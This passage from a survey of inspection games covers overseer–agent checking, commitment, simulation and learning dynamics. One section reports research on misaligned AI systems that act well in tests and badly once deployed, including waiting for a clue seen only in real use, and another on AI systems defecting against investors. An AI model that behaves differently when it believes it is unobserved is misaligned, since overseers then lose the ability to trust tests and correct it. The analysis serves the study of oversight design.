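The overseer does better still by committing to a high pass mark. Only qualified applicants then find preparation worthwhile, and further accuracy always helps her. In the example, she could earn nearly the full 0.8. Competition can have a similar effect, because an overseer with one place to fill takes the applicant with the highest score and has no pass mark to relax. The result also depends on her decision being all or nothing. Si and Zhou find no such problem when the applicant's reward rises smoothly with his estimated ability.

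### Promises in a long relationship

People who work together for years can sometimes rely on the value of the relationship instead of a binding promise. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) shows which promises this can support. In its example, a visa officer must study each application to learn whether the applicant qualifies. Studying takes effort, and the officer may prefer one answer regardless of the evidence. The overseer pays him a fixed wage and can verify his evidence at a cost, let him do less work, or fire him.

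The overseer and the agent both see a random draw that determines whether she should verify, so he notices if she skips a check. If she does, he stops working and she fires him. She therefore carries out each check as long as it costs less than the discounted value of continuing the relationship.

But the relationship can't support a promise of retirement, under which the officer keeps his wage and never has to work again. Suppose he has no preferred answer, earns 1 a period, loses 0.5 by working and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per period. If he has to work forever, the job is worth 5 to him, and the overseer must verify 11 per cent of his decisions to keep him working. If he could retire after the first successful verification, retirement would be worth 10 to him, and she would need to verify only 5.6 per cent of them.

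If the agent has to pass several verifications before the overseer retires him, the prospect of retirement lets her verify less at every step. Ahmadzadeh finds that these savings add up to enough to make some relief from work worthwhile, however cheap verification is, so an overseer who can commit always retires the agent with positive probability.

An overseer who can't commit can't credibly promise her most generous reward, letting the officer retire from work while keeping his wage. She would fire him on the day he was due to retire, because his wage is more than an idle officer's guesses are worth to her. She can offer only a lighter workload, with enough work still to come to make him worth keeping. Her harshest punishment, firing him, remains credible, because she has no reason to keep an officer who won't work, and he has no reason to work if he expects to lose the job. If the officer's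 bias is large compared with his cost of effort, she eventually fires him even if he has been honest, after a run of unverified decisions that went the way he prefers.

### Simulating the agent

If the agent is a computer program, the overseer may be able to find out what it will do before relying on it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an investor with $100,000 who is deciding whether to let a company's AI system manage her money. If the system cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes the whole $150,000. Without more information she doesn't invest, because the company would gain more if the system defected.

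Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn what it will do, and the system can't tell whether she has. If she always simulated, the company would always make the system cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly. As in the checking game, both sides therefore randomise. She simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, while the system defects 7 per cent of the time. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. A second kind of equilibrium remains, in which the system usually defects and she stays away without simulating.

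When simulation gets cheaper, she still simulates five times in six, because the company's payoffs determine that rate. If the price falls to $1,000, the system defects only 1 per cent of the time and her average gain rises to $23,750.

The overseer pays for the simulation, but it lets the company commit itself, because she can see whether the company has chosen to cooperate before she hands over the money. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both sides in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle. But it can hurt both sides if cooperation depends on the simulated player keeping something private.

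The result changes if the system can randomise in a way that the simulation can't predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar investment, where cooperation brings each side $20,000 and defection moves $100,000 from the investor to the company. Simulation costs $2,000 and reveals only the system's probabilities. The company can then supply a system that cooperates just over 83 per cent of the time, because an investor who has already paid for the simulation will still trust it. But her expected profit is then almost nothing, which doesn't cover the cost of the simulation. The only equilibrium is for her not to invest.

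Simulation becomes useful again if the investor can trust the system partially, with less to gain and much less to lose. In the paper's example, partial trust brings each side $10,000 if the system cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it defects. If the cooperation rate fell below about 88 per cent, she would switch from full to partial trust, which the company wants to avoid. In the resulting equilibrium, the company usually supplies a system that cooperates 88 per cent of the time, but with 8 per cent probability it supplies one that always defects. The investor sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating, and she gains about $3,400 on average. This is much less than in the original example, and it depends on the system not knowing how far she has trusted it.

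### Tests that the agent can't recognise

Simulation reveals what a program will do only if the program behaves the same way when tested. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an AI system that would behave differently during tests if it could. The system is either *aligned*, here meaning that it wants what the overseer wants, or *misaligned*. The overseer can run as many tests as she likes before deciding whether to deploy the system, but she can't punish it.

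Suppose half of all systems are misaligned. Once she deploys a system, a good action gives her 1 and a bad one costs her 1. A misaligned system gets 4 from a bad action and −1 from a good one. If she doesn't deploy the system, everyone gets 0. She may be able to erase its memory between runs and make the tests look exactly like the real task, so that it has to act well with the same probability every time. Her best expected payoff depends on whether she can do this and whether she can commit to a rule for testing and deployment:

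| | System can't tell tests from the real task | System remembers earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer can commit** | close to 0.8 with many tests | close to 0.8 with many tests |
| **Overseer can't commit** | 0.5 | 0 |

If the overseer can commit and the tests are indistinguishable, she can promise to deploy any system that acts well in nearly 80 per cent of a long series of tests. A misaligned system is willing to act well up to 80 per cent of the time to reach deployment, and at that rate it is worth 0.6 to her. She therefore profits from both aligned and misaligned systems.

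The overseer can't do this without commitment. If a misaligned system were worth 0.6, she would want to deploy it whatever the tests showed, and it would then have no reason to act well. In equilibrium, it acts well half the time, so deploying it is worth nothing to her and she is willing to turn it away. This is the same indifference condition as in the checking game. All of her payoff now comes from the aligned systems, but two tests are enough for her to do as well as if she could identify every misaligned one.

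If the system remembers earlier runs, the overseer can still keep it unsure which run is real by committing to a random number of tests, but she must then sometimes deploy it when she would rather test it again. Without commitment, the system can work out that the last run she might ever order must be the real deployment, and a misaligned system will act badly then. Knowing this, she won't deploy at that point unless she would have been willing to deploy without any tests. Working backwards from that last run, Chen and colleagues prove that the tests never help her. In the example, she is left with 0, the value of deploying a system at random.

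Much therefore depends on how well the overseer can disguise a test. Chen and colleagues show that an overseer who can commit can still screen out misaligned systems that notice clues about whether they are being tested, as long as every clue also turns up in tests. If one clue appears only in real use, a misaligned system could pass every test and act badly only when it saw that clue. With the payoffs above, the system would gain from this if the clue appeared in more than a fifth of real tasks.

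## What a mixed equilibrium predicts, and whether players could reach it by reasoning

A manager who has committed to reworking one page in five has an obvious reason to do it. Without that commitment she has none, because in the mixed equilibrium she does equally well at any checking rate. The analyst likewise does equally well at any violation rate, so it is hard to see why either of them should choose the equilibrium rate.

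One reply is that people do sometimes randomise on purpose. In *Lecture 14*, a set of notes on mixed equilibrium, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) doubt that this helps. Tax authorities audit at random, but they do it to influence taxpayers, so they care what the audit rate is and would like taxpayers to know it. That describes an overseer who can commit. Game theorists have therefore looked for other interpretations of the probabilities that don't require anyone to randomise.

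### Small private differences

John Harsanyi answered that the payoff table is only an approximation. Some weeks the manager is busy and minds an hour of checking more than usual, and some weeks the analyst badly wants his two hours. Harsanyi's *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973) showed that small private variations of this kind can produce the equilibrium rates even though each player always has a definite best choice. Game theorists call this result *purification* because pure strategies take the place of mixed ones.

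Suppose the agent's gain from cutting corners is equally likely to be any value between 1 and 3, and the overseer's loss from a check is equally likely to be any value between 0.5 and 1.5. Each player knows their own figure for today's page but not the other's. The penalty is still 10 and the harm is still 4.

The overseer checks when her loss is below 4x, the average harm from trusting. Her loss is spread evenly over a range of length 1 that starts at 0.5, so

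y = 4x − 0.5.

The agent cuts corners when his gain exceeds 10y, the average penalty. His gain is spread evenly over a range of length 2 that ends at 3, so

x = (3 − 10y)/2.

Solving the two equations gives x = 0.190 and y = 0.262. The agent cuts corners whenever his gain is above 2.62, and the overseer checks whenever her loss is below 0.76. A player is indifferent only if their gain or loss falls exactly on the cutoff, which has probability zero. The other player can't see that gain or loss, so the choice still looks random to them.

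| Agent's gain | Overseer's loss from a check | Agent cuts corners if his gain is above | Overseer checks if her loss is below | Violation rate, x | Checking rate, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ± 1 | 1 ± 0.5 | 2.62 | 0.76 | 0.190 | 0.262 |
| 2 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 0.05 | 2.05 | 0.97 | 0.243 | 0.205 |
| 2 ± 0.01 | 1 ± 0.005 | 2.005 | 0.997 | 0.249 | 0.201 |

As the private differences shrink, the violation rate approaches 0.25 and the checking rate approaches 0.2. The formulas k/r and g/p hold however large the differences are, if k and g stand for the cutoffs instead of the averages. The overseer makes only the checks that are least burdensome to her, so her cutoff is below 1 and the violation rate is below 0.25.

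This changes the earlier result about penalties a little. With the widest spreads, doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the violation rate from 0.190 to 0.159, because the overseer needs fewer checks to restrain the agent and can save them for the weeks when they are least burdensome to her. With spreads of 0.1 and 0.05, doubling the penalty lowers the rate only from 0.243 to 0.240. Tsebelis's claim that penalties don't matter is therefore nearly true when payoffs hardly vary, but becomes less accurate as they vary more.

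Purification requires the private differences to be independent of each other. If both people are busy at the end of the quarter, the analyst most wants to cut corners in the same weeks when he can guess that his manager won't want to check, so the calculation above no longer applies.

The rates can also be very sensitive to small changes. Osborne and Rubinstein criticise a related idea, in which a player's choice depends on a private signal that has no bearing on the payoffs. They object that people usually have reasons for what they do, and that if a manager's decisions depend on her breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset everybody's expectations. Harsanyi's version avoids the first objection, because the manager has a reason to check when checking is quick, but the second can still apply. In the middle row of the table, if every check became three minutes (0.05 of an hour)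 quicker without the analyst knowing, the manager's cutoff would stay at 0.97 but her checking rate would jump from 0.205 to about 0.7. With the wider spreads, it would rise only from 0.26 to 0.31.

Economists still use such payoff variations. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) adds them to games with several stages, to settle what a player should infer from a move that nobody expected. The same problem came up with reputations. If every agent was supposed to be careful and an error appeared anyway, Bayes' rule gave no answer. If some agents might have unusual payoffs, an error always has some chance of happening, so the rule can be applied.

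### Uncertainty in the other player's mind

The probability of 0.25 could also describe the manager's belief about the analyst, rather than anything he does. The analyst has already decided about today's page, but the manager doesn't know what he decided. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat mixed strategies this way, as one player's conjectures about another.

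For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. In the checking game, suppose the manager thinks the page has a 30 per cent chance of being bad, and the analyst knows she thinks so. He can work out that she will check, so he will be careful. But she knows he expects a check, so she must be certain the page is sound, which contradicts the 30 per cent. A similar argument rules out every pair of conjectures except 0.25 and 0.2.

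Knowing someone's exact conjecture requires knowing a great deal about them, and the theorem leaves open how anyone would learn it. An equilibrium in beliefs also predicts very little. As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, it requires only that each player's action be a best response to those beliefs. Every action in the checking game meets that requirement, so the equilibrium is consistent with an analyst either cutting corners on today's page or working carefully.

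*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines this idea with the older one that people randomise to hide their plans. In its model, players differ in how likely they think it is that the opponent will find out their mixed strategy. A manager who fears a leak has a positive reason to roll a die, because a leaked checking rate just above 0.2 would restrain the analyst as effectively as an announced one. The paper shows that typical mixed equilibria of two-player games can arise from such fears, with nearly every player strictly preferring what they do.

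### Habits in a population

Nash suggested reading the probabilities as shares of a population. Suppose a firm has 1,000 analysts and 1,000 managers, re-paired at random for each page. If 250 of the analysts always cut corners and 200 of the managers always check, no one randomises and no one can gain by changing habits. A manager has a one-in-four chance of receiving a bad page because a quarter of the analysts produce them.

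The pairing has to be anonymous, because a manager who recognised one of the 250 would check him every time. The number of analysts matters too. In an office with ten, checking isn't worthwhile if two cut corners and is always worthwhile if three do, so no set of fixed habits gives exactly a quarter. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011) shows more generally that some mixed equilibria have no counterpart in a finite population. In games where each player has two choices, the equilibria that do have one are those with neutral evolutionary stability, which roughly means that a few newcomers with a different strategy wouldn't do better than everyone else.

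Osborne and Rubinstein add that this reading needs to explain what keeps the shares where they are. When exactly a quarter of pages are bad, a manager does equally well by checking or not checking, so the number who check could drift from 200 to 300. If it did, people who cut corners would do worse than those who don't, and some would stop. Whether the shares would then return to the equilibrium or keep cycling around it depends on how people adjust.

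### Rates, and no single act

None of these readings predicts whether the analyst has cut corners on today's page. If the private differences are small and change from page to page, or if the manager meets a new analyst each time, the equilibrium does predict how often pages will be bad. About 25 pages in every 100 should be bad, and the count should fall between 17 and 33 in about 95 per cent of such batches. The manager should also check good and bad pages at the same rate, so about 5 pages in 100 should be both bad and checked. Data on a few hundred pages could refute these predictions. An equilibrium in beliefs doesn't predict a frequency. An analyst could cut corners on twenty pages in a row without contradicting it, as long as his manager still believed the chance of a bad page was a quarter.

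Some theorists don't think equilibria should be judged as predictions. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, regards game theory as a study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, not as an attempt to predict behaviour. He argues that theorists call a strategy a plan of action but don't use the word consistently in that sense, and mixed strategies are one of his three examples. In his view, an equilibrium strategy also includes the considerations that make the plan a good one. A checking rate of 0.2 would then be partly the analyst's expectation of being checked, at which he is willing to take either action. This view is coherent, but it is of little help to anyone who wants to know how many bad pages to expect.

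### Learning to forecast an opponent

If the manager eventually sees how good each page was, she would presumably change her mind about an analyst who stays at twenty bad pages in a row. Two people who play every day have evidence about each other, and perhaps they could reach the equilibrium by learning from it. They would have to learn something, because the analyst's equilibrium rate is k/r and he may not know the manager's k or r.

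*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which this works. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with a *prior belief*, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might follow over the whole game. Each updates this belief by Bayes' rule and always makes the best choice given what they currently believe. Each prior must also contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player is actually using. In the long run, both players then forecast each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

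Suppose the manager thinks the analyst cuts corners at a fixed rate of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5, and considers the three equally likely. If his true rate is 0.25 and 25 of the first 100 pages are bad, she will be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the rate is 0.25. She learns it easily because it was one of the three rates she considered possible at the start.

(The equilibrium they reach needn't involve rates of 0.25 and 0.2. The repeated game has other equilibria, including the arrangement described earlier in which the manager never checks and the analyst cuts corners on one page in ten.)

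When the analyst and the overseer are both optimising, their forecasts of each other can be wrong. Suppose each cares only about the current page and thinks the other acts at random at some fixed rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After ten pages, three have been bad and the overseer has checked two. By Bayes' rule, she puts the chance that the next page is bad at 4/12, or 33 per cent. This is above the quarter at which checking becomes worthwhile for her, so she is certain to check. He puts the chance of a check at 3/12, or 25 per cent. This is above the fifth at which care becomes worthwhile for him, so he is certain to be careful. Both forecasts are wrong, because the next page has no chance of being bad and is certain to be checked.

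Neither player's prior contained a grain of truth, because each allowed only for opponents who randomize at a fixed rate, while each faced an opponent whose action was fully determined by the history of play. The players could widen their priors to include such opponents, but this changes their best responses, and the new best responses may again be strategies that the other player hasn't allowed for.

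Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that in many repeated games, if both players' beliefs are varied enough to satisfy a condition he calls neutrality, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would never be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalises the result by showing that for a large class of games, no beliefs can satisfy three demands together. Roughly, these are that players could learn to forecast any strategy in a certain set, that their own best responses belong to the set, and that the set is reasonably diverse.

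Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that this requirement is too strong. Players who optimise need to be able to learn only the strategies that an optimising opponent would use, rather than every strategy in the set. Under this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players want their actions to fit together. An overseer and an agent are in nearly the opposite situation, so the result gives little obvious reason to expect that they could learn this way too.

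### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

All these results concern players who update particular kinds of belief by Bayes' rule. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) allows players to start with any beliefs and learn from the past in any way.

Foster and Young's example is *matching pennies*, in which two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If the stake is a dollar and both want money equally, each can work out that the other should show heads half the time. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the players show, so neither player knows exactly how much the other wants each prize.

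The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium has both players randomizing over all their actions. Before play begins, every payoff shifts by a small random amount and then stays fixed. Each player learns only their own payoffs, but both know the probability distribution behind them. They then repeat the game forever, see every action, and always act optimally given their forecasts. The theorem holds however heavily they discount the future, as long as they discount it somewhat.

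Here, to "predict" means to forecast the probabilities the opponent intends to play, not the action that results. If the opponent intends to show heads with probability 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 is perfect. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between forecast and intention shrinks to zero over time, which allows any number of bad forecasts as long as they become rare.

Foster and Young prove that when the payoff alterations are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The reasoning is easiest to follow in the checking game when the manager and analyst care only about the current page.

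Suppose the overseer and the agent both forecast well, and each is certain to make one particular choice. Each then predicts the other's choice, exactly or nearly, and picks the best response. But the best responses form a circle, so for any pair of definite choices, at least one player would do better by switching. Both can therefore forecast well only if at least one of them intends to randomise.

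A manager who optimises exactly will randomise only if her forecast probability of a bad page is precisely k/r. After ten pages there are about a million possible histories, and so at most about a million possible forecasts. These forecasts can't depend on her private k and r, because the analyst doesn't know them and so can't act on them. The list of possible forecasts is therefore fixed before her payoffs are drawn. Because k/r is drawn from a continuous range, the probability that it exactly matches a forecast on the list is zero, however many pages they play. The same argument applies to the analyst, whose forecast probability of a check would have to equal g/p.

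So neither of them ever randomises, and on every page at least one of them makes a bad forecast. James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that players who care only about the present can't learn to play mixed equilibria, whatever they believe.

Patient players are harder to analyse because they might settle into an elaborate but predictable pattern. Foster and Young rule this out using the fact that one player's winnings almost exactly equal the other's losses. If both forecast well, neither can expect to do much better than break even. A player who strongly favoured one action would let the other profit easily, so both must keep randomising for many rounds in a row. They would then have to be indifferent between whole courses of action, and again, the payoffs that would make them indifferent have probability zero.

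Foster and Young remark that the theorem also holds for a much larger class of games, and their description of that class would cover the checking game. The argument above supports this for players who care only about the current page, but the claim is too broad for patient players. Suppose the manager never checks and the analyst cuts corners on every tenth page. After any breach, the analyst would expect a check on every page and the manager would expect every page to be bad. Both discount by a factor of 0.95 a page. If he cuts corners early, he gains 2 and nothing afterwards, while keeping to the arrangement is always worth at least 3.1 to him. If she checks a page she knows to be bad, her total discounted loss is 20, against about 10 if she lets it pass. Small changes in their payoffs don't reverse these comparisons. Both are therefore optimising exactly, and each forecasts the other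 perfectly every day. This is possible because both gain from the arrangement, whereas two people matching pennies have nothing to gain by cooperating.

### How much the impossibility result rules out

Jordan also proved, in 1991 and 1995, that if players start with correct beliefs about how payoffs vary and draw the right conclusions from what they see, their expectations converge to Nash equilibria. Foster and Young explain that his two results are compatible, though they sound like opposites. Suppose 100 managers have slightly different payoffs and the same history of checks. On the next page, 20 of them are certain to check and 80 are certain to trust. If an analyst forecasts a 20 per cent chance of a check, his forecast matches the share of managers who check but is wrong for every individual manager, including his own.

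This is purification again, except that Foster and Young's players have tastes that never change, while each player in the worked example had a new private figure for every page. If the manager's loss from a check really does change from page to page, the analyst's forecast of 0.205 is exactly right, because even the manager doesn't know before a page arrives whether she will check it. In Foster and Young's model, whatever makes an opponent's choice look random is a fixed fact about that opponent. Harsanyi's model seems closer to an overseer whose workload varies from week to week, and Foster and Young's is a better fit for an automated checker whose loss from a check is constant.

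The impossibility also depends on exact optimisation. Suppose the manager ignores differences smaller than 0.01 hours a page. She is then willing to randomise whenever her forecast is between 0.2475 and 0.2525. A learner's forecast can fall within that narrow range, so the argument that indifference has probability zero no longer holds. This reply is convincing, since nobody would act on a difference of a hundredth of an hour, but it shows only that the equilibrium is possible. Inside that range, she is just as willing to check every page as to check one in five, so we still need to explain why she would choose the equilibrium rate.

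Average play may settle down even if the players' forecasts don't. Foster and Young accept this, saying that the players have difficulty predicting each other but an outside observer may still see regular behaviour. If each player uses the other's past frequency of each action as a forecast for the next round and responds to it, average play in games like matching pennies converges to the mixed equilibrium, although neither player ever randomises. This result doesn't establish whether other ways of learning do the same.

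Bad work and checks can occur at their equilibrium rates even when the players are not in equilibrium. Suppose that exactly 25 of 100 pages are bad and the manager checks exactly 20. In the mixed equilibrium, about 5 of her checks find bad work and she loses 100 in total. If she can tell when the analyst is likely to cut corners, all 20 checks might land on bad pages, and she would lose only 40. If he can tell when she is likely to check, all 20 might land on sound pages, and she would lose 120. An observer who counted only bad pages and checks could not distinguish the three cases.

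## Whether players who learn settle at the equilibrium

The share of managers who check may drift away from a fifth, and how the analysts and managers react determines whether it returns. A *learning rule* is a procedure a player uses to change strategy in response to past play or payoffs. An equilibrium is *stable* under a learning rule if play returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if play moves further away. Play can also circle the equilibrium at a distance that depends on where it started.

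### Circling the equilibrium

The *replicator equations*, which come from evolutionary biology, describe a population in which people copy whoever is doing better. For the checking game they are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − py)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(rx − k).

The last bracket in the first equation is what an agent gains by cutting corners instead of working carefully, and the last bracket in the second is what an overseer gains by checking instead of trusting. Each choice spreads while it gives a better result than the alternative. It spreads fastest when the population is evenly split, because people then most often meet somebody who does the opposite.

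The equations can also describe two individuals. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) uses an equivalent form in which each player keeps a running total of what each choice would have earned, and makes each choice with probability proportional to the exponential of its total.

Under these equations, one quantity never changes:

H = k ln x + (r − k) ln(1 − x) + g ln y + (p − g) ln(1 − y).

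To check this, we add the contributions of x and y to dH/dt. H changes with x at the rate k/x − (r − k)/(1 − x), which simplifies to (k − rx)/(x(1 − x)). Multiplying by dx/dt gives (k − rx)(g − py). The same steps for y give (g − py)(rx − k), so the two contributions sum to zero.

H is highest at the equilibrium and falls in every direction away from it, so the points that share a lower value of H form a closed loop around it, and play circles that loop forever. If play starts with half of all pages bad (a violation rate of 0.5) and a checking rate of 0.2, the overseer gains by checking, so the checking rate climbs and agents begin to take more care. The violation rate falls to 0.08 before rising again, the checking rate moves between 0.09 and 0.35, and play returns exactly to its starting point.

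Over a full lap, however, the averages of x and y equal the equilibrium rates. In the second equation, ln(y/(1 − y)) changes at the rate rx − k. Since y returns to its starting value after one lap, rx − k averages zero, so x averages k/r. The same argument applied to the first equation shows that y averages g/p.

Over a lap, the managers also catch and miss as many bad pages as they would in the equilibrium. Dividing the second equation by 1 − y shows that y(rx − k) also averages zero over a lap, so the average of xy is k/r × g/p, or 0.05. The managers' average loss is therefore the same too, and an observer with complete totals could not tell the cycle from the equilibrium.

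If the players had not settled at the mixed equilibrium, bad pages would come in clusters. At the equilibrium, a bad page gives no information about the next one. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, suggest looking for this clustering in experiments.

A larger penalty doesn't lower the average violation rate over the cycle either. Ishikawa and Fontanari point out that it changes the shape of the loop but leaves the average at k/r. In their abstract, they call the loops stable limit cycles, which isn't quite right. Play that starts near a stable limit cycle converges to it, but here each starting point has its own loop, as their conserved quantity shows.

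### Overshooting and looking ahead

The replicator equations assume continuous adjustment, but managers and computer programs adjust in steps. In *gradient play*, each player changes their rate in proportion to what they would gain by raising it. With a step size of h, the new rates are

x + h(g − py) and y + h(rx − k).

Let u and v be the distances of x and y from their equilibrium values. The step turns u into u − hpv and v into v + hru. If we measure the overall distance from equilibrium by the square root of ru² + pv², the cross terms cancel when we square and add, and the distance grows at every step by a factor of

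√(1 + h²pr).

Play therefore spirals outward, whatever the step size. With h = 0.01 and the usual payoffs, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1.002. A lap takes about 99 steps, so each lap is about 22 per cent wider than the last. A violation rate that starts at 0.26 instead of 0.25 reaches zero after about 16 laps. It can't go lower, so from then on it swings between 0 and about 0.53.

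The spiral arises because each player reacts to the other's rate from before the step. If they take turns, with the overseer reacting to the agent's new rate, play goes back to circling. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but neither change makes play move toward the equilibrium.

The payoffs don't pull the players toward the equilibrium. The overseer's gain from checking more depends on the violation rate, not on how much she already checks, so she has no reason to ease off as she passes 0.2. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, find that this pull is also missing in games made up of pairwise interactions wherever all players mix over all their choices.

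Players can supply the damping themselves by looking ahead. Under an *optimistic* rule, each player assumes that the latest change in payoffs will repeat. The overseer then responds to rx − k plus its change since the last step. If bad work is becoming rarer, she starts to cut back her checks before the violation rate has dropped to 0.25. This makes the equilibrium stable. With h = 0.01, the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by 0.998 at each step, so each lap is about 18 per cent narrower than the last.

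### Learning from the whole record

The rule described earlier, making the best choice against the other player's past frequencies, is called *fictitious play*. Suppose that, of the first 100 pages, 50 were bad and the overseer checked 20. Play then goes roughly as follows.

| Pages | Agent | Overseer | Bad pages so far | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101–200 | works carefully | checks | 25% | 60% |
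| 201–600 | works carefully | trusts | 8% | 20% |
| 601–733 | cuts corners | trusts | 25% | 16% |
| 734–767 | cuts corners | checks | 28% | 20% |

The next lap has runs of about the same length. Each lap of 667 pages contains 167 bad pages and 133 checks, which are the equilibrium proportions, so the unusual start gradually matters less. After the second lap, the share of bad pages is below 27 per cent. Pangallo and colleagues credit Koichi Miyazawa's 1961 work with the general result that fictitious play converges in games with two players and two choices each.

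Only the overall frequencies converge. The analyst alternates between long runs of careful work and of bad work. The manager loses about 667 per cycle. If she noticed the runs, she could check only the 167 bad pages and lose 167.

That opportunity is a reason to doubt such cycles would last. Pangallo and colleagues discuss this objection, which goes back to the economist John Muth. A player who could guess the pattern would do better than the rest, and the others would eventually copy her. They reply that forecasting takes effort, and that players with competing ways of forecasting can produce complicated patterns of their own. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why a manager would fail to notice 500 careful pages in a row.

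The length of a player's memory matters a great deal. If both players respond only to the previous page, they cycle through the four outcomes, one per page. Half of all pages are then bad, and the overseer checks half of all pages. Both players average −1.5 a page, which is worse for each than the equilibrium payoffs of 0 and −1.

Pangallo and colleagues studied a family of learning rules with fictitious play and this short-memory rule at its extremes. In games like the checking game, players who adapt quickly tend to cycle. Their play can even be chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different history. Players who forget quickly and respond weakly to payoffs settle down, but possibly far from the equilibrium.

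A smoothed version of fictitious play shows why. Suppose each player usually makes the better choice but sometimes makes the worse one, more often when the payoffs are close. In the usual formula, the odds of checking are e raised to the power (rx − k)/T, where T measures the noise. The agent's odds of cutting corners follow the same formula, with g − yp in place of rx − k.

If each frequency moves steadily towards these noisy responses, play spirals inward at any level of noise. But it settles at the wrong rates:

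| Noise, T | Violation rate | Checking rate | Violation rate if the penalty doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.291 | 0.053 |

The penalty matters again because a noisy overseer doesn't reduce her checks enough to cancel the effect of raising it. If the penalty doubles, the agent would keep violating at the old rate only if the overseer checked half as often, which would leave the average penalty unchanged. But her checking rate depends on how much bad work there is, so she wouldn't halve it unless violations fell.

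*Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) surveys learning by automated traders and explains *regret*, the amount by which a player would have done better by sticking to the best single choice throughout. A learning rule is *no-regret* if the average regret per round shrinks to zero against any opponent. Whichever no-regret rules the players use, the long-run frequencies of the outcomes form a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed choice before each outcome occurs.

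In many games, a large range of frequencies meets this condition, but in the checking game only the equilibrium frequencies do. Each player must do at least as well as with either fixed choice, which gives four inequalities, and no other frequencies satisfy all four. The manager and the analyst can therefore reach the equilibrium frequencies without knowing anything about each other's payoffs, though this guarantee does not cover what happens on the next page.

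### What fails in larger games

The checking game is unusually well behaved because its cycle passes through only four outcomes. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a game similar to rock-paper-scissors, with three choices for each player, in which fictitious play does not settle at the equilibrium. As Biggar and Papadimitriou explain, play that starts near the only equilibrium spirals away and then cycles through six outcomes. Each run of a single outcome is longer than the one before by a constant factor, so earlier runs never become negligible and the overall frequencies keep swinging.

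Biggar and Papadimitriou also cite a proof by Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström that explains the difference. The averages in fictitious play do not converge if play follows a repeating pattern of more than four outcomes in a two-player game whose equilibrium mixes all choices. Ulrich Berger showed that fictitious play converges whenever one player has only two choices. Shapley's problem therefore cannot arise when the overseer can only check or trust, however many ways the agent has to cut corners, but it may arise if the overseer can also choose a partial check.

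Shapley's example concerns one rule. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a broader result about *uncoupled* rules, under which a player's behaviour doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. They showed that no uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game if strategies change smoothly and each change depends only on the current strategies and the player's own payoffs. Their counterexample has only one equilibrium, which is mixed.

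The checking game illustrates why. Suppose exactly a quarter of pages are bad, and the manager currently checks 30 per cent of them. If the analyst gained 3 from cutting corners, 30 per cent would be the equilibrium checking rate, and her rule would have to leave it unchanged. She doesn't know what he gains, so her rule must leave it unchanged whatever his payoffs are. The same is true of every other checking rate, so the rule can't move her back towards 20 per cent.

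The optimistic rule avoids this problem because it has a memory. When the violation rate passes through a quarter, the overseer can remember whether it was rising or falling and adjust her checks accordingly. Toonsi and Shamma call rules that store information like this *higher-order*. They prove that if a game is built from pairwise interactions and has an isolated equilibrium in which every player mixes over every choice, some uncoupled higher-order version of gradient play converges to that equilibrium when play starts nearby. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly.

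However, the same paper proves that each such rule fails in some other game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extend the positive result to finite games in general, and to players who see only the payoff of the choice they made. They also construct pairs of games for which no rule can learn the mixed equilibria of both. Some mixed equilibria can be learned only by rules that are themselves unstable, and these may fail to find the best choice even when payoffs never change. So players who don't know which game they are in can't pick a rule that is sure to work.

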